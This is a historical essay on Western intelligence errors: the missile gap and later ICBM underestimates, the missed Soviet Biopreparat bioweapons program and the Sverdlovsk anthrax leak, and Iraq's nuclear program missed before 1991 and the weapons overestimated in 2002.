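The highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers circulated most widely in Washington. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that people can emphasize one end of an estimate's range for political reasons. In the missile gap debate, many people never saw the whole range. Kaplan writes that Symington and most other Democratic critics heard only the Air Force's figures. From 1959, the same was true of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Its analysts tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they considered low cases, without knowing that some agencies expected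 50.

When the administration lowered its figures, critics suspected a trick. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. At a Senate hearing later that month, Lyndon Johnson said the members wanted to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the new figures also reflected better evidence, but did not convince them.

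Eisenhower was less worried, because he remembered the bomber gap. In 1958 he had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the predicted Soviet bombers had not appeared. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had depended on false assumptions about production. Kaplan writes that this made the president feel secure in resisting the new alarm about missiles. Few members of Congress knew enough about the bomber estimates to draw the same lesson.

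John F. Kennedy, one of the senators who had supported the Air Force's warnings, won the presidency in November 1960. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) counts the missile gap among the factors that influenced that very close election. It is hard to know whether the missile gap decided the result.

### The correction of 1961

The correction began in August 1960, when the first fully successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona program, returned its film. It had taken more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, although its images were less sharp. Another satellite photographed an ICBM site that December, and by the summer of 1961 photo interpreters had ruled out many of the suspected sites.

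Analysts also learned that the Soviet Union was developing a second type of ICBM. In October 1960 one exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people, and test flights began early in 1961. The first ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its super-cold fuel for long. The new one was smaller and used fuel that could stay in the tanks. With a better missile coming, the Soviet Union had little reason to build many of the first type.

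In April 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American officers for the first time. He told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM program hardly existed yet, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone could not settle the question, but it made analysts re-examine their evidence. Inlow thought that, after three years of urgent effort, the evidence on production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

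The agencies still revised their estimates in stages. In June 1961 the CIA estimated current Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers, the Air Force at 120 or more, and the Army and Navy at "a few". The agencies had found few sites, but they could not tell whether this was because their coverage was poor or because few existed. On 6 September Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, sent the White House a paper for the president, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, which called the CIA's figure "probably too high" and explained that the agency had wrongly assumed a steady deployment of the first ICBM.

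On 21 September the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian). They cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers and said it would not grow much in the coming months. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be deployed. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 250 in mid-1963.

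The missile lead had in fact belonged to the United States since 1961 at the latest, and Bird and Bird think probably since 1959.

### Too few medium-range missiles

While they were overestimating Soviet ICBMs, the agencies underestimated the number of missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 250 launchers for these shorter-range missiles by mid-1961 and then stop adding more. Garthoff reports that they raised their forecast of the final number to 350 to 450 in September 1961 and to 550 to 650 in July 1962. They did not forecast 700 to 750, the range that included the final number of 709, until March 1963, when about 600 launchers were complete and 75 more were under construction.

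By the fall of 1961, the agencies' count of existing launchers was fairly accurate because satellites had photographed about 50 sites in the western Soviet Union, but the agencies misjudged when construction would stop. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, as he does for the medium bombers. In October 1963, the agencies admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (Office of the Historian, 1963) that they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviets had built so many launchers.

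British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence, perhaps the same, but their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than the American ones. The American error must therefore have come largely from analysts' assumptions. But British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor for most of the period, even though these were the missiles that threatened Britain. Mirror-imaging of the American kind cannot explain that, because no British planner would have regarded Europe as a secondary theater. Analysts in both countries were also slow to change an estimate once they had made it.

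### Did analysts overcorrect?

After 1962 the agencies began to underestimate the future ICBM force as well. Garthoff lists the forecasts.

| Date of forecast | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Analysts may have been so embarrassed by the missile gap, a false alarm, that they overcorrected and were slow to raise the next alarm.

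The timing does not fit the overcorrection explanation well. The low estimates of medium-range missiles date from the missile gap itself, when nobody had anything to overcorrect for. The first ICBM forecasts after the correction, in September 1961 and July 1962, were still somewhat too high according to Garthoff, even though embarrassment should have had its strongest effect then.

The pattern of the errors also suggests that fear of raising a false alarm did not cause them. Analysts with that fear might have played down new construction, but the agencies reported it, and from 1963 they were accurate about existing launchers and those due in the next year or two. They were wrong about later years, for which they had no photographs and had to estimate how large a force Soviet leaders would want.

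In the 1963 estimate, the analysts also gave their reasons. They judged that the Soviets did not seem to be trying to match the United States in numbers, that a moderate force would be enough to deter an attack, and that civilian needs and other military programs would compete for the money. A temporary halt in ICBM deployment in 1962, apparently for technical reasons, supported their view. Garthoff finds the assumption about numbers hard to understand in later years, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Even the Air Force, which had forecast 1,450 Soviet launchers for 1966, expected only 600 to 900 by 1970 when it dissented in 1964.

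That last change is the best evidence for overcorrection. The written reasons can't rule it out, because an analyst who feared repeating the missile gap error would have found modest Soviet goals easier to believe and probably wouldn't have said so in an estimate. The agencies also kept forecasting too few missiles for several years, even as the Soviet force outgrew their forecasts. But a mistaken view of what Soviet leaders wanted is enough to explain these errors, and the same kind of mistake had produced the earlier overestimates. Garthoff writes that the low forecasts later heightened American concern about the Soviet buildup. In 1976 an outside panel, Team B, called the estimates too complacent, although nearly all of its criticisms proved wrong.

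The missile gap may have contributed to the underestimates in a different way. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes them to a failure to see what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Those deployments grew partly out of the alarm of the late 1950s, when the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. The mistaken fear of a gap may therefore have raised the number of American missiles that the Soviet Union later set out to match. That fear cannot fully explain the American buildup, because the Kennedy administration knew by September 1961 that there was no gap and kept building.

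## Biopreparat: the Soviet biological weapons program that the West largely missed

Satellites could end the belief in a missile gap because the Soviet Union had to put its missiles where a camera might find them. Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons, which spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, livestock or crops. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program any country has ever had. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organization that passed as a maker of medicines and vaccines.

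For about ten years Western intelligence services correctly suspected that the Soviet military was working on biological weapons in breach of a treaty. But they underestimated the program as a whole and missed its largest part, Biopreparat, whose purpose they did not learn until one of its institute directors defected in October 1989.

### A ban and a secret decree

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the US biological weapons program on 25 November 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that Britain then proposed a treaty against such weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators settled the final wording, dropping the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological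 weapons. The three countries signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party secretly approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program, which dated from 1928. The government set up Biopreparat in 1973. Its institutes did enough civilian work to look like genuine civilian institutes, and the armed forces kept their older laboratories running.

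### Counting staff and sites

Several accounts put the whole program at about 65,000 people but divide that total differently. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimated that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and the Defense Ministry's laboratories another 15,000. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) counts only the roughly 30,000 Biopreparat employees who belonged to the weapons program. It adds 15,000 people from the military and 10,000 from the agriculture ministry, which leaves about 10,000 of the total for other bodies such as the health ministry and the Academy of Sciences.

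The figure of 65,000 also appears in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Davis and Smithson differ by 20,000 on Biopreparat alone and much of the information originated with a few former insiders.

Estimates of the number of sites depend on what is considered a weapons site. Davis lists 52 sites under Biopreparat but notes that some were garages, workshops or cover operations. Smithson counts just under 40 Biopreparat sites. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities for the entire program, including those of three ministries, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

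How much these places produced is less certain. According to Smithson, the CIA and the Pentagon thought that Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, exaggerated the amounts, but later visitors to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan found an astonishing capacity. The two claims are compatible. Leitenberg writes that at least seven or eight plants existed mainly to start production if a major war seemed near, so their wartime capacity was far greater than their peacetime output.

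Sources disagree more sharply about missiles. Davis wrote that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of any such warhead, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes his and Zilinskas's conclusion that nobody ever completed or tested the system usually named. Some of the people who revealed that the West had underestimated the program may therefore have overestimated this part of it.

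### What the West suspected before 1979

American analysts had clues long before Biopreparat existed. The Soviet Union's main open-air test site for biological weapons was on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. German intelligence files from the Second World War had identified the island as a biological weapons test site, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security that fitted a military facility. But analysts expected a Soviet site to look like an American one. Smithson reports that in 1965 they still declined to call the island a biological test site, partly because its test grids were small and unlike those at American proving grounds, and partly because it had no sophisticated airstrip.

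In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had some biological weapons capability but that its military was skeptical of such weapons, whose effects were slow and unpredictable. Smithson calls this assessment far off the mark. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) cites a Biopreparat scientist who said that the program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. Senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. The CIA may have been roughly right about Soviet military opinion in 1969, but Soviet leaders changed course two years later.

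American intelligence services were badly placed to notice the program. Davis writes that after 1969 Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and transferred or retired the people who understood biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe the American intelligence of the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk in the Urals, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. The wind carried the spores over neighborhoods to the southeast, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

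*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified documents. The first report appeared six months after the outbreak, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. As more details emerged in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring of 1979 and found signs of a serious accident that they had not recognized at the time, including roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defense minister.

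In October 1979 the CIA thought the evidence was insufficient to blame an illegal weapons store. By March 1980 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought it pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents and probably to the development or production of weapons. According to an official summary from October 1981, a working group of specialists saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still kept some anthrax for warfare, but thought it only "possible" that Sverdlovsk still had an active weapons program. By then the Soviets were moving anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, and American officials did not learn the full extent of the plant there until after the Soviet Union broke up.

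The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted it because most of it was second-hand and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The deaths went on for nearly two months, so analysts believed that the victims had first inhaled spores and later eaten contaminated meat. But Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that the meat would have caused. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible".

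He changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores. His team plotted where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause illness, so tainted meat was not needed to explain why the deaths were spread over a long period.

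The intelligence analysts had identified the cause correctly but got several details wrong. In 1986 the DIA thought that an explosion had released as much as 10 kilograms of spores, and it repeated reports of hundreds of deaths. Meselson estimated the release at less than a gram, and Smithson puts it at about 100 grams. The amount mattered because a very small release might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. Later admissions made that explanation hard to defend. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, told President George H. W. Bush that it had happened at a biological weapons installation.

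### Yellow rain

While American officials were pressing the Soviet government about Sverdlovsk, they made a second accusation, which was probably false. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance falling from the air, later known as "yellow rain". American intelligence agencies concluded in a February 1982 special national intelligence estimate, summarized by Wampler and Blanton, that Soviet-developed toxins best explained all the evidence. They attributed thousands of deaths in the region since 1976 to chemical and toxin attacks.

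Scientists, including Meselson, found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees. American and British government laboratories tested many samples and could not confirm the toxins. Nothing learned since about the Soviet program shows that it produced the toxins. The charge was probably a false alarm, though a few specialists still defend it.

The false alarm about yellow rain toxins made the correct warning about Soviet biological weapons harder to believe. Officials paired the two charges in their case against the Soviet Union, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) presents the toxin charge on its first page, before the evidence on Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think that the failure of the yellow rain accusation probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk. An outsider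 could reasonably have trusted the agencies less after such a mistake, but would then have dismissed a warning that was true and, if anything, too mild.

### What the agencies had worked out by 1989

By the mid-1980s American analysts had a fairly good outline of the program's military side. In the 1986 booklet they concluded that the Soviet Union had developed and produced biological agents and was still testing ways to deliver them. They placed the large production sites under the Defense Ministry. They also believed the ministry was paying for work at civilian research institutes and using genetic engineering to develop better agents. Other American reports of the 1980s, which Smithson describes, identified at least seven military facilities and suggested that other ministries might be involved.

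The booklet also describes the Soviet biotechnology industry, which the government had made a priority in 1974. The analysts thought the industry had good civilian reasons to exist, since it made vitamins, antibiotics, vaccines, and animal feed that saved foreign currency. They were right, which is also why the industry made such good cover for weapons work. Zilinskas explains that the 1974 decree on civilian biotechnology was the second of two, and that the first, a top-secret decree issued in 1971, gave priority to military uses.

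Government officials did not fully trust these assessments. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said that the estimates of the period "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they had gone beyond the evidence too often.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He told his debriefers how large the organization was and that it was developing genetically engineered pathogens. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin documents showing how Soviet leaders responded. Before the protest, the foreign ministry had proposed being a little more open about Sverdlovsk. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that any exchange of information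 would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and the diplomats backed down.

A few days after the protest, Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as they drove to Zagorsk, a town near one of the military's own biological institutes. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true. In August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program, without success.

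The two governments kept the matter quiet. The Spectator (1993) first named Pasechnik in the British press in January 1993. By then Alibek had also defected, in the autumn of 1992, and had described the genetic engineering, reserve production plants and plans for using the weapons.

| Counted from | To the DIA's warning, March 1980 | To Pasechnik, October 1989 | To Alibek, autumn 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
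| Secret approval, end of 1971 | 8 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| Signing of the treaty, April 1972 | 8 years | 17½ years | 20½ years |
| Treaty in force, March 1975 | 5 years | 14½ years | 17½ years |

It therefore took five years for the West to have good reason to think the Soviet Union was cheating, and at least about fifteen years for it to understand the scale of the cheating.

Biopreparat stayed hidden for about 16 years, which gives a rough idea of how likely Western services were to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that they had the same chance of discovering it each year. If that chance had been 20 percent, the probability of the program staying hidden for 16 years would have been less than 3 percent. At 10 percent, it would have been about 19 percent. One case can't establish the true figure, but this one makes a high annual chance of detection hard to believe. The discovery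 also depended on one man's decision to defect.

### Why Western services missed it

Smithson notes that biological laboratories and fermentation plants look much the same from outside whatever they make, and that even inside it is hard to tell peaceful work from military work. At Stepnogorsk, an analyst could identify the bunkers in a photograph but could not have known that the main buildings were weapons factories. The DIA admitted in 1986 that disease research for peaceful and for military purposes was "virtually indistinguishable".

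The convention did not provide for inspectors, who might have gone inside the facilities. The Soviet government could simply declare that it had no biological weapons, as it did when the convention took effect, and refuse visits to Sverdlovsk on the grounds that the city was a closed military area.

The remaining way to detect the program was through informants. Biopreparat raises doubts about the National Research Council's confidence in them, since tens of thousands of people worked there and no senior scientist reached the West for 16 years. Smithson describes how the secrecy worked. Scientists moved through levels of access. At the second level they were told that their work was for defense against an American program, and only at the third that it was offensive. Few people knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of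 4,200 staff had the clearance needed to know that the work was for weapons. Only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, watched everyone. Far fewer people could therefore have exposed the program than worked in it.

Western governments also made little effort to look. Davis blames what he calls "nuclear blindness", the mistaken belief that "it is only the size of the bang that matters". A country with thousands of nuclear warheads seemed not to need biological weapons. Nixon's decision had left the impression that such weapons did not work well, although American tests had shown that they did. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official still called the threat nebulous. His account is partly the complaint of a specialist whom governments had ignored, but other evidence supports it. According to Smithson, Pasechnik's testimony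 overturned a British and American assumption that states with nuclear weapons would do without biological ones.

Even first-hand testimony did not immediately change that assumption. One American scientist who questioned Alibek dismissed his account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". Others could not see why any army would want to make a deadly virus deadlier. Serguei Popov, another scientist from the program, said American intelligence officials did not debrief him until eight years after he reached the United States, and then hardly asked about his past work. Both men were available and willing to talk, so a shortage of sources cannot be the whole explanation.

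### The American program that Moscow believed in

The Soviet Union, in turn, overestimated the American program. Many people in the Soviet program believed, or said they believed, that the United States had never given up biological weapons. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 reviewed evidence of a large American program and called for a Soviet one to match it. The United States did have a program then, but Nixon ended it in 1969. Soviet officials did not trust him. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, while the United States was converting them to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

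The United States had encouraged this distrust. Leitenberg recounts that from 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by mid-year.

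How much difference the deception made is unclear. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that it may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax program. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, after interviewing former officials and scientists and finding no mention of it in Central Committee documents. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The timing is also consistent with the deception having had an effect, since Soviet leaders approved the expansion within months of the last false messages. On the other hand, Soviet intelligence never located an American site after 1971, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet services must have known from their own raw reports that the American program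 was over.

The expansion also had reasons that did not depend on that belief. Zilinskas mostly credits it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Soviet biology had fallen far behind during the decades when the state suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. His ally General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military program, needed an answer to colleagues who thought the program was useless.

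The idea of a hidden American program served both men's interests. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov probably told doubters that the United States had moved the work into private companies and universities. Nobody in Moscow could easily disprove this, because the old military sites would show no weapons work whether the program had moved or ended. The Soviet Union itself did something very similar when it moved weapons work into Biopreparat.

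All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings crude, but they had no way to check the claim. Belief in an American program probably did more to keep people working than to start the Soviet program, whose leaders had other motives and did not act as if they needed proof.

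### What the visits of 1991–1994 settled

In January 1991 a joint British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat sites. Smithson reports that the Soviet leadership had approved the visits to calm suspicions, and that Mikhail Gorbachev required weapons work to resume afterwards. Staff removed what evidence they could and memorized cover stories.

The preparations did not fool the Western experts, who by 1994 had visited seven research, development and production sites. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and explosives, buildings hardened against attack, and far more protection against leaks than the stated work required. They concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting research on plague. No single finding proved that a site had made weapons, but together the findings did not fit the civilian explanation. The visitors could also compare what they saw with Pasechnik's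 account, which a routine inspector would not have had.

In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister confirmed that the country had run offensive research and development until March of that year, in violation of the treaty. Western aid programs later helped convert many of the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which gave outsiders enough access to be confident that the work there had become civilian.

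In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to its military laboratories. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996, and no Western expert got in. Smithson notes that Russia still has not opened its core military sites and that the US government concluded in 2025 that Russia was "extensively modernizing" the facilities it had inherited. Russian officials have gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program.

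So it remains unclear whether the military part of the program ever fully stopped. Historians also don't know for certain whom the Soviet Union meant to attack. Leitenberg thinks the likely targets were Europe and China, because the aircraft that carried the weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Some former weapons scientists agree about China, while others describe plans to use contagious diseases against American survivors of a nuclear war.

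### Can anyone verify the ban?

The first Western visits to Biopreparat took place just as members of the Biological Weapons Convention were reconsidering inspections. From March 1992 a United Nations group of experts met in Geneva to look for measures that could show whether a state was developing or producing biological weapons. Negotiators later drafted a protocol to add verification to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the negotiations themselves (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*), which was further than most governments had expected it to go.

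One American argument rested on the same problem that photo interpreters had been unable to solve. An openDemocracy article explains that inspectors at a biotechnology plant may find only equipment that a civilian manufacturer would also need. They cannot conclude much from a secret military laboratory either, because the treaty allows defensive research. On this view, a clean inspection report would reassure other governments more than it should. The Soviet Union had been ready to hide its weapons work behind real vaccine production, and it might have passed an inspection.

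Supporters of inspection can reply that Soviet staff had months to prepare in 1990 and still failed to deceive the visitors. Smithson adds that UN inspectors in Iraq later forced an admission of a biological program there. The reply is strongest when inspectors can return, question staff and compare what they see with other information, and weakest when they make a short visit to a site nobody has reported on. In the Soviet case, the inspectors came only because of a defector, and they learned nothing about the buildings that Russia kept closed.

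Inspections might also have changed what the Soviet Union was willing to keep. Politburo documents cited by Leitenberg show that Soviet leaders began discussing the program in November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected. At the time, they were negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that would bring foreign inspectors into the country. They proposed to destroy the biological weapons stockpiles, which they could not have explained to an inspector, but to keep the laboratories and factories.

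## Iraq: a nuclear program missed before 1991 and an arsenal imagined in 2002

In 1991, the year Western experts first visited Biopreparat, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium for a nuclear bomb. This was another large weapons program that intelligence services had missed. In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and already had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had in fact destroyed its stocks of those weapons years earlier and had not tried to rebuild the nuclear program.

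In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, to explain the overestimate of 2002. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, published in 2005, traced much of that error to the failure to detect Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. Analysts whom Iraq had deceived then were determined not to be deceived again. There is good evidence for this link, but it doesn't explain why the same agencies did not believe, for almost ten years after 1991, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

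### What inspectors found in 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US agencies estimated that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They based this on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons program, but Iraq had one. It had been pursuing uranium enrichment since the early 1980s, and by 1990 it had built four experimental centrifuges and was also working on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to separate heavier and lighter uranium atoms. The United States had used this method for its first uranium bomb and then dropped it as too expensive, which may be why few analysts were looking for it.

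The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, had been inspecting Iraq all along. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the agency check their civilian nuclear material. In practice, inspectors checked only the material a government declared, at the locations it declared. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, they verified reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment elsewhere on the site. The inspectors' findings about the fuel were sound but almost useless as evidence that Iraq had no weapons program.

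After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The IAEA took charge of nuclear matters, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq moved equipment to hide it. In early summer 1991 the IAEA confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of enrichment, and they admitted to a large program. US agencies concluded that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

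The discovery also changed how the IAEA inspected other countries. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at sites a government had not declared, and the agency began to use more intelligence from member states. It later began taking wipe samples to look for traces of enrichment. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state reports much more of its nuclear-related work, such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, but now they also tried to establish whether it was complete. A state could still refuse to accept the protocol and the wider access it gave inspectors.

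### Weapons destroyed without a record

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, at first expected the inspections to be short and ineffective, so he declared some weapons and hid others. When the inspectors proved more intrusive than expected, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries, to destroy most of the hidden stocks. Kamel's men did so in the summer of 1991, secretly and without proper records. This made inspectors less likely to find a forbidden weapon, but it also left Iraq unable to prove later that the weapons were gone.

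Iraq kept al-Hakam, a factory that had made biological agents, while denying that it had ever had biological weapons. In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraqi officials about the country's imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. After Kamel defected to Jordan that August, Iraq released a large cache of documents and admitted that it had made 30,165 liters of biological agent before the 1991 war. US agencies had estimated up to 1,000 liters.

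Kamel also told UN inspectors that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. The documents confirmed what he revealed about the old programs, but no comparable records could confirm that the weapons were gone. A January 2006 CIA review of the agency's own errors, quoted in PJ Media (2012), concluded that Iraq's statements had become mostly accurate by late 1995. At that point, analysts had just learned how thoroughly Iraq had lied before.

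Two discoveries in 1998 deepened the suspicion. American tests found traces of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead, although Iraq denied having put VX into weapons. Inspectors also found an air force document indicating that Iraq had used fewer chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s than analysts had thought, so more might be left over. Both discoveries concerned events before 1991, but analysts took them as signs of what Iraq was still hiding.

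Saddam stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December. After they left, the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons. One senior policymaker said the intelligence agencies were "running on fumes".

Some people who knew the inspections well, including Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, thought Iraq had little left. According to a book review, Readly's *The US vs Saddam* (2024), Ekéus told George W. Bush five years before the 2003 invasion that the nuclear threat was over, and he spoke of the end of the biological program as a great prize.

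US agencies were also fairly restrained in their judgments of Iraq's nuclear program. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not say whether it had started. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps toward rebuilding the program.

### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action against Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) within three weeks instead of the usual several months. The Senate Intelligence Committee later noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that the agencies had never before produced an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

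According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies had high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs", meaning that they believed there was more in Iraq than they could see.

The later findings in the table come from the Iraq Survey Group, which took over the search for weapons after the invasion. According to the CIA, the US government set up the group in May 2003 because military and CIA teams had been looking for Iraqi weapons specialists separately, with poor results.

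| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence | Dissent in the key judgments | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | Moderate | Aluminum tubes and other purchases | State Department on the whole claim, Energy Department on the tubes | No attempt after 1991 |
| It had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them | High that it had the weapons | One defector, "Curveball" | None | Stocks destroyed in 1991–92, no mobile factories |
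| It had chemical weapons and was making more | High that it had the weapons | Satellite images of trucks, gaps in Iraq's accounts | None | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991, no new production |
| It had missiles that exceeded the UN's 150-km limit | High | Flight tests | None | Correct |

The agencies also judged that Iraq was developing small drones, probably to deliver biological weapons. Air Force intelligence disagreed, arguing that such small aircraft were mainly for reconnaissance, and the Survey Group's findings supported that view.

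### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets.

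The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq already made, and the same alloy, which Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless told the other agencies that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

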